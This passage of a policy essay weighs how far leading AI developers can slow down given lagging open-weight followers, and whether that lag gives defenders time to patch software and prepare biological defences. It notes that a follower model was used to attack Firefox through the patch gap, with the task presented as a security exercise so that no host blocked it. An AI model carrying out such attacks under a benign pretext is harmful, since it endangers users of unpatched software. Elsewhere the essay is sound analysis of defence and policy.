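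This assumes that the follower's pace doesn't depend on the leader's, but followers learn from the leader's methods and often train on its outputs. If halving the leader's pace slowed the follower by a quarter, the follower would need 24 months to draw level, and the leader could delay itself by 12 months instead of six. A follower that could only copy would never overtake the leader, so it would place no limit on the leader's delay. *America First* (2026) suggests that slowing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere too, but describes this as speculation.

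The leader's restrictions matter for the same reason. Amodei wants America to stop selling advanced chips to China and to crack down on large-scale distillation, which Anthropic says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the frontier. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that distillation had already become harder, that Chinese developers were falling behind as a result, and that this was why Anthropic felt able to slow down. The commenter gave no measurements, and Anthropic could have slowed down for other reasons. But if a longer lag gives careful companies more time, even people who think followers are harmless in themselves have a reason to prevent distillation.

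Parrack argues that America can slow down because its real advantage is computing power, where it leads China by about nine to one. It could use part of that power to match China's pace of research and the rest for safety, security and deploying AI. Slowing down might not even lose much time, because accidents cause delays too. OpenAI's had already led to pauses and a cancelled release, and Parrack estimates that such failures, together with failed training runs, had delayed it by weeks to months. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly thinks that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China.

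This reply depends on America keeping its advantage in chips, which smuggling could erode. It also addresses only the fear of being overtaken. A Chinese developer that maintains its own pace will publish the same capabilities on the same dates, however much computing power America has.

### How much the leaders have slowed so far

Anthropic has delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the alignment of its models. It says no incident prompted the delay. Some readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just moved its computing power to another stage of its normal work.

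The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, estimates that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is so small because research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low.

A "waiting period" would do more. Under this rule, a company could not use a significantly better model to improve its successors until some time had passed. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland's group expects that keeping to it while AI takes over research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation, the group expects that delay to be about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work to arrive 3.5 to 5 months later than otherwise.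 These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

Each of these delays is shorter than the 6 to 12 months by which American companies usually lead Chinese ones. American companies could therefore match Anthropic's delays so far, or observe the waiting period it wants governments to require, without losing their lead to Chinese developers. Competition among American companies limits delays more, because they are usually only a few months apart. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in that race. A law that slowed all American companies equally would remove much of this pressure, and only then would their lead over Chinese developers become the main limit on how long they could wait.

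The commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave an example of how rivals can discourage a company from stopping alone. Suppose that powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first, and a 60% chance if another company does. If Anthropic withdraws and the other company wins, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points. Even if a general halt were completely safe, stopping would be the better choice only if it had more than a 50% chance of persuading everyone else to stop. Every company can reason like this about its rivals, and each probably trusts itself most.

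### Longer slowdowns

Lifland thinks even the full American lead would be far too short. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, because nobody is close to knowing how to make superintelligent AI reliably safe. The group wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an agreement with China. If China refused, the group thinks America should resume as slowly as it could without losing. So even in the fallback plan of people who consider Anthropic's plan much too weak, a follower's speed determines how slowly the leader can go.

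If Lifland is right, followers matter a great deal, although the leader would still build the most dangerous system. If Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the danger, an American lead of 12 months might be just enough, but six months would not be. The importance of this indirect route therefore depends more on how hard it is to make the leader's systems safe than on what followers can do.

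Pacing also requires governments to know whom to regulate. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that most ideas about AI safety assume a few companies that control access to their models, and that publishing the weights of a model like Kimi K3 breaks this assumption. A pause in frontier training could continue after such a release, because regulators could still watch the few data centres large enough for that training. But the release gives many more people a strong model to study and build on, and some of them might find cheaper ways to improve it.

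A long agreement to pause AI development would eventually have to include developers who are too small to threaten the leader today. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed to train an equally capable model every eight months, a five-year pause agreed by America and China would have to cover developers with less than a hundredth of the leader's computing power by the end, unless the pause also slowed research on those algorithms.

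## Whether the lag gives defenders enough time

A lag also gives everyone else time to prepare for the follower. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this time an "adaptation buffer", which starts when a capability first appears at the frontier and ends when it has spread widely. In that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences.

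Toner wrote the essay in April 2025 in reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's nonproliferation plan. Toner agrees with them that AI could soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks, and that society isn't ready. But the cost of reproducing a fixed level of capability keeps falling, so a ban would have to cover more people every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch only enrichment plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

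The buffer can be longer than the lag, because testers may see a capability coming before the leader has it:

buffer = warning before the leader reaches the capability + lag

If uplift trials give six months' warning and followers trail by six months, defenders have a year. Toner therefore supports better forecasting and modest delays to open releases.

Toner also describes how a buffer could fail. Very fast progress might bring several new dangers at once. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. The companies that run power and water systems might react too slowly. The argument covers only misuse, since Toner is much less confident that people could adapt to AI systems beyond their control.

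### What defenders can do with the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Safeguards and release decisions act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the other three, without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. The distinction resembles the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

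For an attack on a power grid, the framework gives three kinds of measure:

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example through agreements between countries to prosecute attackers.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example through AI tools that protect networks.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example through spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

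Remedies are useful when nobody can predict the attack. A spare transformer helps whether a hacker, a storm or an engineer's mistake destroyed the first one.

Whether there is enough time comes down to a comparison. A defence is ready if

time to develop it + time to put it in place < buffer

Without early warning, defenders have only the length of the lag to prepare. UK AISI estimated in July that this lag was four to seven months for cyberattack.

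### Firefox: hundreds of fixes in a month

Project Glasswing was an attempt to use such a buffer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and repair software flaws before attackers had a similar model. By 22 May these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. In June Anthropic invited roughly 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

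Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* is the best public record of what a partner did with its findings. In 2025, Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox each month. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in a single release, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. More than 100 people contributed code.

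At the 2025 rate, 423 fixes would have taken well over a year. Mozilla made them about four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, so the buffer was long enough for these bugs. But Mozilla rightly doubted that it had found every flaw. Epoch AI's researchers later used GLM-5.3 to attack six Firefox versions released in September and October.

Human researchers had earlier reported several ways of escaping the restricted part of Mozilla's browser that handles web pages. All of them used the same weakness in the browser's design, so Mozilla changed the design instead of repairing each case. In Mozilla's logs, the AI models repeatedly tried this kind of escape and failed. Design changes like this can keep working after a buffer ends, because they also block attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

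### The open-source backlog

Much of the internet runs on open-source software that volunteers maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects, and by 22 May it had told their maintainers about an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws. The maintainers had patched 75. If we count from the announcement of Glasswing 45 days earlier, the remaining 455 would take

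75 / 45 ≈ 1.7 fixes a day
455 / 1.7 ≈ 270 days

The last fix would arrive in February 2027, more than ten months after the announcement. A follower with a lag of four to seven months would catch up before then.

This estimate was too pessimistic in some respects. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the reports were only weeks old. Anthropic also missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But it also acknowledged a real shortage of people. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked it to slow down.

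The later figures cover flaws of every severity, so they should be compared with the total for May, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
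| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers sped up from about 65 fixes a month before 22 May to 97 a month afterwards. They also seem to fix the worst flaws first, since 75 of the first 97 fixes were for serious ones. If that share held, and maintainers dealt with old reports before new ones, they would have cleared the original 530 in about the third week of November. That is roughly three months earlier than the first estimate, but almost three months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

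Meanwhile the backlog tripled, because new reports arrived more than six times as fast as fixes. At the recent pace, patching the other 4,458 flaws would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no more.

Many of those reports may not need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, some at the maintainers' request. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not consider them vulnerabilities. If every project rejected that share, about 1,600 real flaws would remain, and fixing them would take 16 months. Curl may be unusual, since outside security firms confirm 94% of the Anthropic findings they review.

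The number of fixes is also in dispute. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, with 15 added since September. Anthropic withholds many details until a flaw's disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that the company was asking people to trust data it would not release. If VulnCheck's count is closer to the truth, the buffer fell short by much more.

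A patch also doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw that the US government lists as known to be under attack has risen from 32 days to 43. On average, attackers start using a newly disclosed flaw within a day.

More money and tools could speed this up, but volunteers also need rest. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that the team handling security reports for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped work from 17 September to 6 October. Unpaid volunteers do most of the security work in that field, and the team wanted to show that taking a break was acceptable. No emergency arose during the break, and September was still the team's busiest month so far for published flaws.

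So far, the missed deadline has not led to a disaster. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found only two that attackers were known to have used. But defenders can't rely on attackers failing to find the rest, because other people were evidently finding some of the same bugs. An earlier VulnCheck post identified 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

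### When a fix helps the attacker

An attacker can use a published fix to find out where the flaw was. The time between when a fix is published and when users receive it is called the patch gap, and GLM-5.3 exploited this gap in its $1,000 attacks on Firefox. Ament and colleagues had presented the task as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked it.

The lag offers little protection here, because each new fix gives attackers a new period to exploit the flaw before users install the update. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix becomes public at a random point in that cycle, it is public for an average of three and a half days before it is released. GLM-5.3's fastest attack took 12 hours, which would leave an attacker an average of three days to use it before the release, plus however long users took to install the update.

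Glasswing may have made this problem worse for people who update late. Each of its fixes makes the software safer for those who install it, but also gives attackers a clue about the flaw in copies that haven't been updated.

Ament and colleagues recommend that developers shorten testing before release and keep fixes private until they can deliver them. Open-source projects find it hard to keep fixes private because they usually write their code in public. They have often relied on embargoes, in which a few people know about a flaw and keep quiet until a fix is ready. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that embargoes are losing their value because AI agents can work out the flaw from small public clues.

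Keeping source code secret helps defenders less than it used to, as Mythos Preview's attacks on Windows showed. Ament and colleagues expect this threat to grow as open-weight models improve, but they don't say whether these models will favour attackers or defenders overall.

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn Firefox fixes into attacks, and urged faster patching, before Epoch AI showed that a follower could do the same. The warning gave browser makers some time, but a company that takes 43 days to install an urgent fix needs to change how it works, and a few months may not be enough for that.

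### Follower models as defensive tools

Follower models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after American models refused its requests. It ran the model on its own computers, so no other company's rules could interrupt the work. Aspen Digital concludes that organisations should have such a model ready before an attack.

Defenders can also use followers to look for flaws. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400. The security company Aisle says open models with a good harness (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) can match or beat Mythos Preview's findings in some open-source programs. Cisco has released small open-weight models called Antares that help verified defenders locate vulnerable code.

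These are the developers' own claims, and the number of flaws found doesn't show how many have been fixed. Maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. A follower that produces another thousand reports adds to the backlog unless it also checks them and writes usable fixes.

There is some evidence that models behind the frontier can help defenders patch flaws quickly. In May Anthropic reported that its customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, which was then on general sale and weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview. That is more than three times as many fixes as open-source maintainers had made by November in response to Anthropic's reports. The customers were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer to approve each change. GLM-5.2 does about as well as Anthropic's public models of that period on some agent tasks,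 so a company with similar control over its code could perhaps get similar results from a follower.

How much someone gains from a follower model depends on what they had before. Glasswing's 200 or so partners already had a stronger model. A small company outside the programme gains a cheap tool that it can run without showing its code to anyone. A criminal whom Anthropic would have banned gains just as much as the small company, and needs to find only one flaw that the company has missed.

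The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, thinks criminals are gaining faster than defenders. The essay appeared in September, soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model that almost anyone with some savings can run continuously. Because so little human effort is needed, an attacker can automatically repeat the same attack against many targets. jyn praises Glasswing but thinks defenders have about a year to fix security.

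### Biological defences take longer

Toner's suggested defences against biological threats include screening orders for synthetic DNA, preparing to make vaccines quickly and stockpiling protective equipment. Better air filtration is another common proposal. The lag in general capability is about four to eight months, and most of these defences take longer than that to put in place.

A company that makes DNA can screen orders by checking whether they match a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Many large suppliers already use software to do this voluntarily, but making everyone use it takes longer. President Biden ordered rules on screening in October 2023, and officials published them in April 2024. They were due to take effect in April 2025, 18 months after the order, and only for federally funded buyers in the United States. In May 2025 President Trump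 ordered officials to revise or replace the rules. A determined buyer could also look for a supplier in a country with no such rules.

A longer lag does not give vaccine developers a head start on a new pathogen, because they can begin only once somebody has identified it. Governments can still use the lag to build factories and plan trials. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost 11 months later. By the end of 2021, about half of the world's population had received a full initial course. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccines, wants to cut development to 100 days. Even in that time, one case would become about 20,000 if cases doubled every week and nothing else slowed them.

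A portable filter can clean the air in a classroom on the day it arrives, but equipping a country takes far longer. The United States has about six million commercial buildings, so fitting all of them with better filters within six months would mean finishing 33,000 a day. At 1,000 a day, it would take more than 16 years. Filters work against any airborne germ, including one nobody has designed yet, but they do much less against diseases that spread by touch or through water.

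Protective masks are the defense that comes closest to being ready within the lag. In February 2020 China raised its output from roughly 20 million masks a day to over 100 million. A government that ordered masks when a leading model first reached a dangerous capability could have a large stock before a following model reached it, and could keep that stock for years.

In April 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, because developers could foresee such models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, open-weight models probably caught up with the first model that prompted Anthropic to adopt stricter protections. If those open-weight models were really dangerous, the buffer lasted five to nine months, at most half the time the American screening rules needed.

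In the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, novices with AI did no better at the core tasks than those without it, which suggests that the models were not that dangerous. If so, the buffer may not have ended yet, and the time since Toner's essay counts as extra warning. That time helps only if governments have used it to build defences. Governments also can't know when the buffer will end, because a trial that would show a model has crossed the threshold takes months to run.

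### Restricting followers or spreading defences

People who want to restrict followers can point to the backlog of unpatched software and the slow pace of biological defence. If defenders need 16 months and have six, delaying the public release of the next model like GLM-5.3 seems an obvious remedy. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but said it could also help defenders.

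Aspen Digital thinks the American government has put too much effort into restricting access to AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for 18 days, and by mid-July officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Organisations now have to plan for losing access to the models that protect them, while criminals can keep using models they have downloaded. Aspen Digital wants the government to give power companies, hospitals and local authorities AI tools and people who can check the results, warning that the tools alone would produce "noise without signal".

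Both approaches affect the number of flaws that defenders repair before a follower arrives:

repairs = fixes per month × months of lag

At 97 fixes a month, open-source maintainers make about 580 in six months. Extending the lag by two months would add about 190 fixes, and so would working a third faster during the original six. The faster pace would also continue after the follower arrived. But a longer lag would postpone attacks on flaws that nobody has found, which faster patching doesn't address.

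A government can do both, as Toner recommends. But restrictions have to come before publication, because no one can recall a published model such as GLM-5.3. They also work only if they can be enforced against the developer. An American ban on using Chinese models would take a tool away from law-abiding American companies without stopping Z.ai from publishing its next model.

The case for restriction is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. A better model won't install a hospital's air filters or vaccinate its patients, and far fewer people have a legitimate need for help with dangerous viruses than with insecure software. A developer could leave virology data out of training, as Greenblatt suggested, and still publish a model that helps companies fix their code.
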